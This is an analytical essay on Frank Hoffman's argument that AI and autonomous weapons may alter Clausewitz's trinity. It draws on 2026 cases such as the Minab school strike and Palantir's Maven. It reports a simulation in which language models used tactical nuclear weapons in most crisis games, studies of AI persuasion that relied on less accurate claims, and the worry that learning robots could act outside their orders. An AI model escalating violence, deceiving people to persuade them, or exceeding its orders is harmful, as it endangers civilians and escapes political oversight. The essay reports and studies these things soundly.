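# Frank Hoffman's "Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons"

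## Clausewitz's trinity and the question Hoffman asked

*Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* is an article by the American defence analyst Frank G. Hoffman. It appeared in January 2019 in *Orbis*, the journal of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. Hoffman asks whether robots, cyber weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) will change only how people fight wars, or also what war is. He approaches the question through Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose unfinished book *On War* was published after his death, in 1832–34, and remains the common reference point of Western military theory.

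Hoffman argues in his abstract that war's nature mostly endures, but that social and technological change can alter it. He says advances in AI will bring a new source of rational calculation into war, changing the relation among the three forces that Clausewitz found in every war. He adds that decades from now, this machine calculation may deserve recognition as a new element of war.

Hoffman, a former Marine infantry officer, retired from the Marine Corps Reserve as a lieutenant colonel in 2001. He worked for about forty years as a national security analyst, with tours at Marine Corps headquarters, the Department of the Navy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. At the time of the article, he was a research fellow at the US National Defense University.

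The *Orbis* article was the last of a few texts Hoffman wrote on the same theme. He laid out the argument at length in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, published in the Winter 2017–18 issue of *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. In May 2018 he published *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are*, a review of a book on autonomous weapons by the former Army Ranger Paul Scharre. One sentence of the review appears almost unchanged in the *Orbis* abstract. In November 2018 he gave a talk at the US Military Academy at West Point, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute published it as *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*. The *Parameters* article and the West Point talk are the sources for the detailed argument, and the *Orbis* abstract is the source for the thesis.

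Hoffman's position hardened a little over time. He closed the *Parameters* article with a section on what will not change: violence, human factors, and chance. At West Point he kept those continuities but allowed that Clausewitz might one day prove wrong in thinking that no apparatus of formulas could produce a commander's judgment. The possible new element first appears in the *Orbis* abstract, where Hoffman hedges it with "may well".

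### Three tendencies and three magnets

Clausewitz's trinity is a set of three tendencies present in every war, which he describes in about half a page at the end of the first chapter of *On War*. Passion is violence, hatred and enmity, which he compares to a blind force of nature. Chance is the play of probability and what a creative commander can make of it. Reason is the subordination of war to policy, meaning that the purpose for which a government fights ought to govern the fighting. English translators have called the trinity "wonderful", "strange" and "remarkable", and they differ over shades of meaning, but Milevski (2026), in *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test*, finds the same three forces in every version.

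Clausewitz then pairs each tendency with a group of people. Passion mainly concerns the people, chance the commander and the army, and reason the government. Scholars call these groups the secondary trinity, and many readers long mistook them for the trinity itself. Villacres and Bassford (1995), in *Reclaiming the Clausewitzian Trinity*, trace the confusion largely to Harry Summers, an American colonel who used the people, the government and the army to explain the defeat in Vietnam. The historians Martin van Creveld and John Keegan later used the same version to criticize Clausewitz. They reasoned that if his theory needs a state with a regular army, it has little to offer on wars between militias and ethnic groups.

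Villacres and Bassford answer by pointing to the word "mainly". Soldiers and ministers also belong to the people, voters in a democracy share in rational decisions, and political leaders often act out of personal need. In their example, Serbia, Slobodan Milošević needed a new basis for staying in power once Marxism was dead, and he exploited ethnic feeling because it was available. Both hatred and political calculation therefore drove the war in the former Yugoslavia, and Milošević himself partly combined the two, whereas Keegan had described the war as apolitical and caused by ethnic hatred alone. This correction has prevailed, and Milevski thinks the old misreading has more or less vanished.

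This distinction affects what one has to ask about robots. If only the secondary trinity counted, an army of machines would raise just the narrow question of replacing one group. If the trinity consists of forces, one has to ask what happens to hatred, luck and political purpose when machines do part of the fighting and thinking. Hoffman treats the forces as primary but uses the groups as a guide to where each force is strongest, which is how public opinion comes into his account of passion.

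Clausewitz ends the passage by writing that a theory of war has to keep its balance among the three tendencies "like an object suspended between three magnets". Villacres and Bassford explain that a pendulum swinging among three magnets never settles into a repeating pattern, because the speed it gains near one magnet carries it into the pull of the others. No single force determines its path. War is more complicated still, since each side has its own passion, chance and reason.

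Clausewitz himself concluded that a theory fixing the relation among the tendencies in advance would be useless. Hoffman therefore objects to the common habit of drawing the trinity as an isosceles triangle. Clausewitz expected the relation among passion, chance and reason to shift from one war to the next, so Hoffman's claim that AI will cause such a shift fits the theory. A claim that AI adds a fourth tendency would not fit, and it needs its own argument.

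### Nature, character, friction and genius

The nature of war is what makes something a war, whatever the period or the weapons. For Hoffman, that is violence, a contest between opposing wills and a political purpose. A bar fight has the first two but no political purpose, so it is not a war. The character of war is how people fight in a given time and place. Prussian infantry at Jena in 1806 stood in lines and fired muskets, while infantry in Ukraine today hide from drones, but both conflicts are wars. Most military professionals hold that war's character changes all the time and its nature never does. Hoffman disputes the second part of that view.

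Friction is everything that makes action in real war harder and less predictable than on paper. Clausewitz writes in *On War*, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." In one of his examples, rain forces a battalion to march for eight hours instead of three, so it reaches the field too late. He adds that an army looks like a single machine but consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Danger and physical exertion make friction worse. Machines feel neither, but they can break down in their own ways.

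Clausewitz uses "genius" to mean the combined gifts of mind and temperament that let a commander act well amid danger and uncertainty. A general may have only half the reports, and those may conflict, yet still recognize that an attack on the left is a feint and keep the reserve on the right while the staff plead for the opposite. Clausewitz calls this recognition *coup d'oeil*, French for "glance", by which he means quickly seeing a truth that others would miss or reach only after long study. Genius also includes the courage and firmness needed to hold to the decision.

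In the trinity, Clausewitz places genius with chance, because uncertainty gives a creative mind room to act. Villacres and Bassford stress that this creativity takes more than rationality. Hoffman's abstract, by contrast, joins "rational calculation and genius" in one prospective element, although Clausewitz had placed them under different tendencies.

### Work, Mattis and the old premise

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense and the Pentagon's leading advocate of AI, had similar doubts. Everyone in the military agreed that AI would change how wars are waged, but in May 2017 Work told a conference at the Applied Physics Laboratory that he had "sinned" by coming to believe it would also change the nature of war. He joked that he had waited to say so until his boss, Defense Secretary James Mattis, was abroad.

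His reasons, as reported in Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017), concerned fear and uncertainty. He asked what fear does in a battle fought largely between unmanned systems. He expected learning machines to give more and more commanders *coup d'oeil*, but he did not expect surprise to disappear. Observers can guess at a new Russian tank's capabilities by watching it on parade, but they can learn what an enemy's AI can do only in combat, and nobody had yet seen how large numbers of such systems would behave when they met. Work also ruled out, for the time being, American weapons that choose their own targets. A missile might carry a list of five approved targets, but if it failed to find the fifth, it would have to destroy itself or dive into the sea.

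An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Hoffman opens his *Parameters* article with an argument the writer Manuel De Landa made more than 25 years earlier, that a new era would begin when people gave machines the job of telling friend from foe. Weapons have moved toward that point gradually. Germany used a torpedo that homed in on sound in the Second World War, and the American Aegis and Patriot air defence systems already have some autonomy in their controls.

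Nine months after Work's confession, Mattis voiced a similar doubt. *AI makes Mattis question fundamental beliefs about war* (Mehta, 2018) reports that on 17 February 2018, on a flight home from Europe, a reporter asked him whether AI would make war less human in its nature. According to the Department of Defense's official transcript, *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C.*, he said that war's nature, like water, has a fixed composition, which includes courage, fear and equipment, while its character is like a chameleon. (Clausewitz wrote that war is *more* than a chameleon.) Drones did not trouble him because, he said, more people probably fly one than fly a manned aircraft. He called AI "fundamentally different", though he thought some human would still have to act, if only to open the garage door to let the machines out. He said he was "certainly questioning" his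 premise that war's nature will not change, but did not have the answers yet.

Neither Work nor Mattis offered evidence, so their remarks should not be treated as findings. The remarks are useful because the two men worried about different parts of the trinity. Work summed up the nature of war as a collision of will, fear, uncertainty and chance, and left politics out. Politics was central for Mattis, who thought war would no longer serve a political purpose if it ever ran on automatic pilot with humans as spectators.

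Hoffman cites similar official forecasts. A 2017 US Army paper allowed for technology challenging "the very nature of warfare itself", and a British paper predicted that some countries would replace large numbers of troops with robots by 2045. In the Modern War Institute's *Class of 2006 War Studies Conference* (2018), the organisers of the West Point conference asked whether AI could reduce the fog and friction of the battlefield and whether the world had reached a "post-Clausewitzian moment". Some doubt has persisted since then. Milevski thinks almost nothing foreseeable could free strategists from the three forces, but allows a possible exception for an AI capable of doing strategy.

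### The seventh military revolution

Hoffman borrowed a scheme from the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray to convey how large a change he had in mind. They define a military revolution as an uncontrollable change that remakes society and the state as well as armed forces. A "revolution in military affairs", by contrast, is a cluster of new weapons, tactics or doctrines whose effects stay within the military. Knox and Murray counted five military revolutions since the seventeenth century. Hoffman read them as alluding to a sixth still under way, and he added a seventh.

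| Military revolution | What Hoffman associates with it |
|---|---|
| 1. Westphalian state system | Taxes and banking to pay for wars; professional militaries |
| 2. French Revolution | National mobilisation; large conscript armies |
| 3. Industrial Revolution | Mass production and standardisation |
| 4. First and Second World Wars | Combined arms, armoured warfare, aircraft carriers, bombers, jets |
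| 5. Nuclear revolution | Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles |
| 6. Information revolution | Networked command, instant global reach, imagery, online mobilisation by extremists |
| 7. Autonomous revolution | Autonomous weapons, robot swarms, self-organising defences, machine learning |

Each revolution builds on the earlier ones, so the seventh would combine the machines of the industrial age with the computers of the information age. At West Point, Hoffman said outright that autonomy will reshape society and the state. This strong claim is a forecast, whereas historians identified the first five revolutions by looking back at their effects. Hoffman called his account a thought experiment and put the technology at least a decade away.

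Even the sixth entry is open to question. In the Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare*, the Army historian John F. Morris accepts that satellites and digital networks let advanced militaries track their own and enemy forces with great accuracy, but judges that they did not change the framework of war. Uncertainty persisted in Afghanistan and Iraq. Morris leaves open whether the changes now under way, including AI, amount to a military revolution, something smaller or something larger.

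The label is also weak evidence about war's nature. Mass conscription and nuclear weapons remade states and armies, but in his texts from 2017 to 2019 Hoffman does not suggest that either added anything to the trinity. If AI is different, the reason must be its effect on passion, chance and reason, not the size of the upheaval. Hoffman has since reconsidered the older cases too. In *The Pentagonian Test*, Hoffman (2026) proposes technology and economics as two further elements, arguing that Clausewitz wrote before large-scale industry and left the material means of war out of his model.

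## What autonomous weapons do to passion, chance and political control

Hoffman predicted that all three tendencies would change because of software that influences what people believe and decide, and machines that fight in place of soldiers. Some of those machines now exist. On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine's army had become the first in the world to take an enemy position using only robots and drones. That June a Ukrainian drone maker disclosed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers in a front-line test two years earlier. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde recounts both cases in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026). However, most evidence on Hoffman's predictions concerns remotely piloted drones, chatbots and software that recommends targets to people, so it tests his claims about autonomous weapons only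 indirectly.

### Automated propaganda

Hoffman thought leaders might use AI to calm or inflame their own population through cyber and social media campaigns, and that enemies would try to do the same to that population. He reasoned that people get much of their news online, where algorithms let a sender produce more messages and fit each one to its reader. These messages change how people feel about a war, and public feeling limits what the government can do. He thought such efforts were already part of war, but expected them to work faster and more often with AI. A US Army War College study he cited added that small actors with little money could have outsized effects this way.

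Experiments support the claim that AI can change minds, but they cast doubt on how much it helps to tailor messages to individuals. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better prompting raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring messages mattered much less. The most persuasive models won people over by filling their messages with factual claims, and those claims were less accurate.

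In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about ten points.

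Hoffman's argument is weakest in the step from opinion to passion. Participants in these studies had agreed to hold a conversation, whereas a propagandist has to compete for attention. Neither study measured enmity towards a foreign people, and warming to a candidate by four points is far from the hatred Clausewitz had in mind.

### Robotic forces and post-heroic war

Hoffman's other argument about passion is that if a government sends machines to fight instead of people, fewer families have a stake in the war, so the public pays less attention and feels less attached to its armed services. Leaders then run less political risk by using force. Hoffman expected more "cabinet wars", a term for the limited wars that eighteenth-century monarchs and their ministers fought with little involvement by their subjects. He thought such wars could also drag on, since a government can sustain a war more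 easily when few of its people die.

Hannah Arendt made a more drastic version of this argument in 1970, as de Roucy-Rochegonde recalls. Arendt feared that an army of robots might let one person destroy anyone at the push of a button, and so end the supremacy of power over violence. Arendt used "power" to mean people acting together. Even a tyrant needs soldiers who are willing to obey, and robots might remove that need.

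Hoffman also made a nearly opposite prediction, that the public may come to see any need to send humans into combat as a sign that policy has failed. At West Point he extended this to human casualties. He linked this attitude to "post-heroic" war, an idea from a 1995 essay by the strategist Edward Luttwak, who argued that rich societies no longer accept heavy losses in wars for limited ends.

These two predictions conflict. Public indifference to robotic wars would give a government more freedom to fight, but a public that treats every dead soldier as a failure would restrict it. Both can hold if they apply to different decisions. A government might find it easy to start a war with machines, then very hard to send troops once the machines fail to win it. Hoffman came close to this point when he wrote that governments may prolong such wars to keep their people out of harm's way, but he never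 compared the two predictions.

The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke examined the first prediction in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), a book of survey experiments on Americans. In experiments of this kind, researchers describe a mission to randomly chosen groups and vary a detail, such as whether drones or ground troops carry it out, so that any difference in support comes from that detail. Walsh and Schulzke found that drones had important but nuanced effects on support for force, so Hoffman's worry has some basis, but drones do not simply remove public restraint. Such surveys also measure support before people have suffered any losses from a war or seen the enemy retaliate or the campaign fail.

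The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026 with an air campaign that relied heavily on automated systems. Nine months later, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a *Newsweek* analysis (O'Connor, 2026), reported that American support for the war was falling fast. President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican losses in the November midterm elections.

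The case counts against the idea that high-tech war leaves voters indifferent, but it is an imperfect test because American personnel were still exposed to attack. It also shows that war can affect the public through more than casualties, since a blocked oil route can hurt voters who know nobody in uniform. Ukraine does not settle the matter either, because its robots spare soldiers in a war for national survival, which is the opposite of a cabinet war.

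Hoffman worried about soldiers as well as voters. He thought that if machines take the risks, the military may lose its identity as a profession with a special and dangerous responsibility, and may drift away from the society it serves. The moral argument behind this fear, as De Roucy-Rochegonde sets it out, is that a soldier's licence to kill rests partly on the enemy's ability to kill the soldier, and robots remove that equality. Distance may also make killing easier. The engineer Mary Cummings argues that a screen acts as a "moral buffer" that makes an enemy's death feel less concrete. The reply is that fighters have been moving away from their targets since the sling and the bow, and that the profession of arms survived both the crossbow, which a church council tried to ban in 1139, and the bomber.

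### Friction from machines

Hoffman was more cautious about chance. He expected human fatigue and fear to matter less at the tactical level (individual engagements). At higher levels, he expected AI to give a clearer picture of the enemy by picking out small changes in large databases, and to reduce human bias in planning. Machines could also update their programming after every engagement, spreading lessons faster than an army can retrain people.

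Hoffman weighed these gains against new kinds of friction. Machines break down, and algorithms degrade when, for example, the battlefield no longer resembles their training data. A system that keeps learning may adapt in ways its commanders never intended. Opposing machines will interact unpredictably, and machines on the same side may too. The enemy will also look for flaws to exploit. Leaders at headquarters who rely on a database are more likely to miscalculate if someone has compromised it.

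Hoffman therefore expected friction to shift from place to place more than to shrink. The best reason to agree is Williamson Murray's point, which Hoffman quotes, that no amount of computing power can anticipate how an enemy will adapt. Better sensors and faster processors do not reduce this problem, because the enemy has them too and is trying to mislead those used against it.

The expected drop in human bias is the weaker part of Hoffman's account, because AI may remove one human bias and increase another. People who believe that software has weighed more data than they ever could tend to approve its output without testing it, which psychologists call automation bias. De Roucy-Rochegonde cites Lavender, an Israeli targeting program that left its operators a few dozen seconds to validate each target. An officer can hardly judge in that time whether a recommendation is right.

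### Maven and the Minab strike

The Iran war produced the most closely examined case of this kind. The US military planned many of its strikes with the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven supports decisions but is not an autonomous weapon, because people still approve the strikes. With its help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

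Strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles from a US airstrike killed 157 people there, including 123 children. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and other counts reach 168 or more.

Three points about the strike have solid support:

- **American forces carried it out.** US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the adjacent Iranian naval facility on the same day, and that no other country in the conflict is known to operate Tomahawks.
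- **The targeting records were out of date.** A preliminary military inquiry traced the error to old target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and later reports agree that the records still listed the school as a military site.
- **The military used Maven in that day's strikes.** This does not by itself tell us whether the program contributed to the error.

The dispute is over how much the software contributed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and old information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old records had little reason to doubt that the building was military. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators looked into whether AI models or data programs were at fault. It also reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic,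 did not create targets directly but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

Later reports linked the software more closely to the error. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school as a target, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation. The headline refers to the personal assessment of David Petraeus, a retired general, not a finding. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

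The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated prompts in the Pentagon's own targeting platform to re-verify old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report of a different failure, in which an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019 but nobody saw the note because the systems holding the information did not communicate. The reports can both be true, since officials may have dismissed general warnings about stale data without ever seeing the note about this building.

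No official American account has settled these questions, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring facility hit the school by accident. That conclusion is compatible with a targeting error, since forces can deliberately aim at a building they wrongly believe is military. Press accounts of the UN report quote different offences. Anzalone quotes "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack".

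It is unclear whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. A human planner with the same records might have chosen the same target, and people make such errors without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But if staff skipped checks because the software let them plan 1,000 strikes in a day, speed was part of the cause, even if every recommendation matched the records.

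Minab therefore supports Hoffman's warning about databases, but it also shows that data can become unreliable without enemy interference. Hoffman wrote of compromised data, which suggests tampering, whereas the Minab records were out of date. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre for autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, told *Newsweek* that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He warned that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing military tasks.

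### Hyperwar and political direction

Hoffman's prediction about reason also centres on speed. He borrowed "hyperwar" from the retired general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain, who used it for fighting so fast that it leaves little room for human decisions. The Marine general James Cartwright had already predicted that decision cycles would take microseconds instead of minutes.

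A cyberattack or a hypersonic missile gives leaders too little time to meet and decide, so the government settles in advance which attacks will trigger which responses, and gives lower commanders or machines the authority to carry them out. When an attack comes, those commanders or machines respond at once, and the enemy's systems answer under their own advance orders. By the time ministers understand what has happened, the fighting may no longer serve the purpose for which they would have chosen to fight. At West Point, Hoffman asked whether a "man on the loop", a person who supervises a system and can step in, might be a "nice ethical artifact that is fatal in future contests".

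Hoffman saw other threats to political direction. Politicians might prefer an algorithm's calculations to their generals' advice. Cyberattacks could make leaders distrust their own command systems in a crisis, and robots that learn for themselves might act outside their orders.

The argument is weakest on delegation, because orders given in advance are still political orders. A cabinet that writes them decides what to defend and how hard to hit back, much as it does when it approves rules of engagement. Political control weakens when events differ from what the cabinet foresaw, so the problem of reason depends heavily on the problem of friction. Hoffman did not expect governments to let an algorithm decide whether to go to war. Whether weaker political direction would change war's nature is a separate question.

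Technology can also strengthen political control. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from Marine Corps University, warns that networks let political leaders direct even small units in real time, and that new technology may concentrate too much control at the top. The two predictions apply to fighting at different speeds. A president can watch and interfere with a raid that lasts an hour, but not an exchange of missiles and countermeasures that takes seconds.

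No war has yet been fought at machine speed between two equally equipped powers, so de Roucy-Rochegonde has to imagine one. Russia lagged behind in AI, and Iran could not answer the American campaign in kind. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to exchange letters and back down. In a contest between machines, stopping to consult a human would put either side at a disadvantage, so each would have a reason not to.

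A simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London gives some idea of what machines might do with that authority. Three leading language models played out 21 nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. After an opponent's strike, they tried to de-escalate only 18% of the time. Payne concluded that they treated nuclear weapons as one more instrument, with little trace of the taboo that has restrained human leaders since 1945. The result is a good reason to keep such models away from launch decisions, but it is weaker evidence for Hoffman's forecast. He feared that governments would delegate these decisions, and the simulation assumes they already have.

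In Iran, political direction suffered more slowly. The president himself made the decision to go to war. But by July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, was reportedly telling Washington that the military had mostly run out of designated targets. The war had still not been won. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told *Newsweek* that targeting software serves to produce as many strikes as possible and does not address whether more strikes bring victory. He thought leaders had confused speed and scale with success. This confusion predates AI, and American commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan. But AI lets commanders run out of targets sooner, which can leave a government no clearer about its aims after causing a great deal of destruction.

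Hoffman did not foresee the problem of who controls the software. On 4 March 2026, after a dispute over the limits that Anthropic placed on military uses of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that a private firm had in effect exercised a veto over how a state used a military capability. "Veto" may be too strong, since a government can penalise one supplier and turn to another. Still, Clausewitz assumed that a state going to war for a political purpose controls its own weapons, and a state that rents its targeting software from a company has less of that control.

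## Machine judgment and the case for a fourth element

Propaganda, robots and faster decisions could all shift the balance among passion, chance and reason, as Clausewitz's theory allows. The abstract of *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* ends with Hoffman's boldest claim, that machine calculation and genius may one day deserve recognition as a separate element of war. He had asked earlier, in the *Parameters* article and the West Point talk, what machines will do to a commander's judgment.

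### From coup d'oeil to "cyber d'oeil"

Clausewitz wrote that the knowledge a commander needs "cannot be forcibly produced by an apparatus of scientific formulas and mechanics". He thought it came only from a talent for judgment, applied to observing people and things. Hoffman explains that officers in Clausewitz's day developed this talent by going to war and by studying past wars critically.

Hoffman drew on another passage, in which Clausewitz allows that a commander can gain talent through reflection, study and thought, without direct experience. If study can partly replace experience, then software trained on far more material than any officer could study might do so too. Hoffman had in mind deep learning, in which programs find patterns in large amounts of data without a person writing the rules. He asked whether such a program could substitute for "seasoning and experience" but left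 the question open. He also noted that Clausewitz prized combat experience above all a commander's other attributes.

Hoffman's best example is the board game Go. A program that started with only the rules played simulated games for three days, worked out its own strategies and, as he tells it, crushed human masters with unorthodox moves. In fact, the program, AlphaGo Zero, proved itself against an earlier version that had beaten the masters. Its skill looks something like coup d'oeil, since it quickly recognised strong moves that people had missed for centuries. But in Go, unlike in war, the rules never change, both players see everything, and nobody disputes who has won. Hoffman acknowledged this difficulty, writing that military software would have to recognise when to break its own rules, an ability he identified with the human genius of warfare.

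Robert Work had predicted that learning machines would give more commanders coup d'oeil. At West Point, Hoffman suggested that this might not go far enough and proposed a "cyber d'oeil", an automated counterpart to the commander's glance that draws on large amounts of data. For example, if Clausewitz's general had to decide whether an attack on the left was a feint, a cyber d'oeil might compare the enemy's fuel deliveries and radio traffic with those before earlier attacks. The results might indicate that the force on the left lacks the supplies for a real assault, though the general would still have to decide whether to believe them.

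Hoffman wavered over how far AI would replace a commander's judgment. In the *Parameters* article he wrote that it would augment a commander's intuition but rarely displace it entirely. In the next sentence he wrote that cyber d'oeil would replace human coup d'oeil, "or at least" augment it. He also expected some "artificial stupidity."

His other proposal builds on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Hoffman used "System 3" to mean a team of human and machine that makes the most of both. He did not say who should prevail when an officer's intuition and the machine's calculation disagree, but he did say that the armed forces needed to know much more about how to teach people to use AI without misusing it. The Minab strike may show how the idea can go wrong. If staff trusted Maven too much, as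 Bloomberg's sources said, they had stopped thinking deliberately themselves instead of combining their judgment with the machine's.

Neither proposal amounts to a new element of war, because cyber d'oeil supports a commander and System 3 includes one. In a table in the *Parameters* article, Hoffman suggested that technology might make more rational decisions with less human genius, but a year later, in the *Orbis* abstract, he attributed genius to the new source. Neither earlier text argues for this change.

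### Element or instrument?

Clausewitz's description of the trinity implies a test for what counts as an element, though Hoffman did not set one out. Clausewitz wrote that the three tendencies are always present in war and compared them to different codes of law, "deep-rooted in their subject". An element should therefore appear in every war and pull the war in a direction of its own.

Machine reasoning fails the first requirement because it was absent from the wars of Clausewitz's time. Hoffman can reply that war's nature is not immutable, so the list of elements may grow. His case then depends on whether machine reasoning influences war independently of the other three elements.

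Machine judgment does not require a fourth element in most of the roles Hoffman describes. An algorithm that estimates the cost of a campaign for ministers is an instrument of reason, and one that detects a feint helps the commander deal with chance. Two automated defence systems might also trigger each other without anyone planning it, but this too falls under chance, where Villacres and Bassford place all forces that are "not the product of human thought or intent".

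Adding a new source of calculation to war is also different from adding a new element to the trinity. In the nineteenth century, the trained officers of the Prussian general staff worked out detailed mobilisation plans and railway timetables. Their work changed how states prepared for war, but it was a better means of carrying out policy, and theorists did not add the general staff to the trinity.

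The trinity classifies forces, regardless of whether one mind or several supply them. Hoffman pairs calculation with genius, which belong to different tendencies. A single machine could supply both, but it would not for that reason require a fourth tendency. Napoleon also supplied both, since he ruled France and commanded its army. Clausewitz fought against him and wrote *On War* largely with him in mind, yet saw no need for a fourth tendency.

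Machine reasoning would have a stronger claim to be a fourth element if it pushed a war towards ends that no government, commander or people had chosen. A targeting system built to maximise strikes might come close if it kept producing targets after they had stopped serving any policy, although its operators could still turn it off. A machine that chose its own ends would be a strategist, and an article in Military Strategy Magazine discusses whether fighting between such machines would still be war. Hoffman, however, told his West Point audience that he did not expect machines to choose their own ends, the development that would best justify calling their reasoning a separate element. He thought a human would still direct the fight "at some level".

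### Handel's criticism and the five magnets

Other writers have wanted to enlarge the trinity for reasons unrelated to machine intelligence. Çalışkan and Liégeois note that some scholars see technology as an autonomous force and would add it as a fourth component. In a guide to *On War* for his students at the US Naval War College, Handel (1997) similarly criticised the trinity for including only intangibles, such as policy, organisation and motivation, and ignoring the material, technological and economic sides of war.

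Handel suggested that Clausewitz may have thought material factors were unnecessary for understanding the nature of war, or may have assumed they were roughly equal on both sides. The second explanation is easy to believe, since Clausewitz fought in the Napoleonic Wars, when opposing armies carried much the same muskets and equipment did little to explain who won. David Betz points out in Military Strategy Magazine that soldiers from 300 years earlier would have recognised most of the weapons.

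In June 2026 Hoffman modified Handel's argument, adding technology and economics to passion, chance and reason. He calls the result "Pentagonian" and describes it as a set of five magnets. He notes that Clausewitz called war a trial of moral and physical forces but built his model only from the moral and psychological ones. Clausewitz used wrestling to show that people can fight without weapons. Hoffman argues that a theory that ignores how states finance wars, produce war materials and use technology is just as useless as one that leaves out any of the original three elements.

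The five-element model of 2026 differs from the idea Hoffman suggested in 2019. The new element in the *Orbis* abstract would be a kind of thinking, whereas the two added in 2026, technology and economics, are physical means, such as a steelworks or a defence budget. Hoffman expected the machine element to emerge decades in the future, but armies have always needed equipment and a way to pay for it. Technology and economics therefore meet the test of being present in every war, while machine reasoning does not.

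They do less well on the second test. Villacres and Bassford call technology "essentially a tool", and Çalışkan and Liégeois also place it among the means of war. Their example is the German invasion of France in 1940. The Allies had more and better tanks but scattered most of them to support infantry, while Germany massed its own and backed them with aircraft. The example shows that equipment does not decide wars by itself, but neither do passion, chance or reason, so it is weaker evidence against Hoffman than it seems. The better objection is that German tanks served whatever purpose Hitler gave them, whereas hatred can turn a war away from its original purpose.

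If AI belongs under technology, the 2026 model makes the 2019 suggestion largely unnecessary, because machine reasoning would become part of a broader element that includes the rifle and the railway.

### Can a machine have a commander's judgment?

Some critics of military AI challenge Hoffman at an earlier step. They doubt that machines will acquire the judgment that he expects of them.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay separate prediction from judgment in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, such as where an enemy brigade is likely to be tomorrow. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, such as whether destroying the brigade is worth the lives of people living nearby. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so data and judgment become more valuable. Both are scarce in war because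 the enemy hides or falsifies data and a government may be divided over what it wants. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make people more important in war.

Betz tells a story from before modern AI that illustrates their distinction. In 2010 the defence analyst James Russell attended a briefing in Afghanistan, where a slide showed red crosses through the Taliban's leaders in the province. Russell remarked that the Americans must be winning. The briefer laughed and told him that he could have seen the same slide every year, because "They just keep coming back." The military had become very good at finding these men but had not worked out what killing them would achieve.

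James Johnson's *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022) focuses on how commanders make sense of a situation. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the orientation stage, people draw on experience, emotion and mental shortcuts to interpret what they have observed. Johnson argues that AI cannot reliably take over this work in complex, new situations. He adds that confining AI to tactical decisions would not solve the problem, because those decisions have strategic effects.

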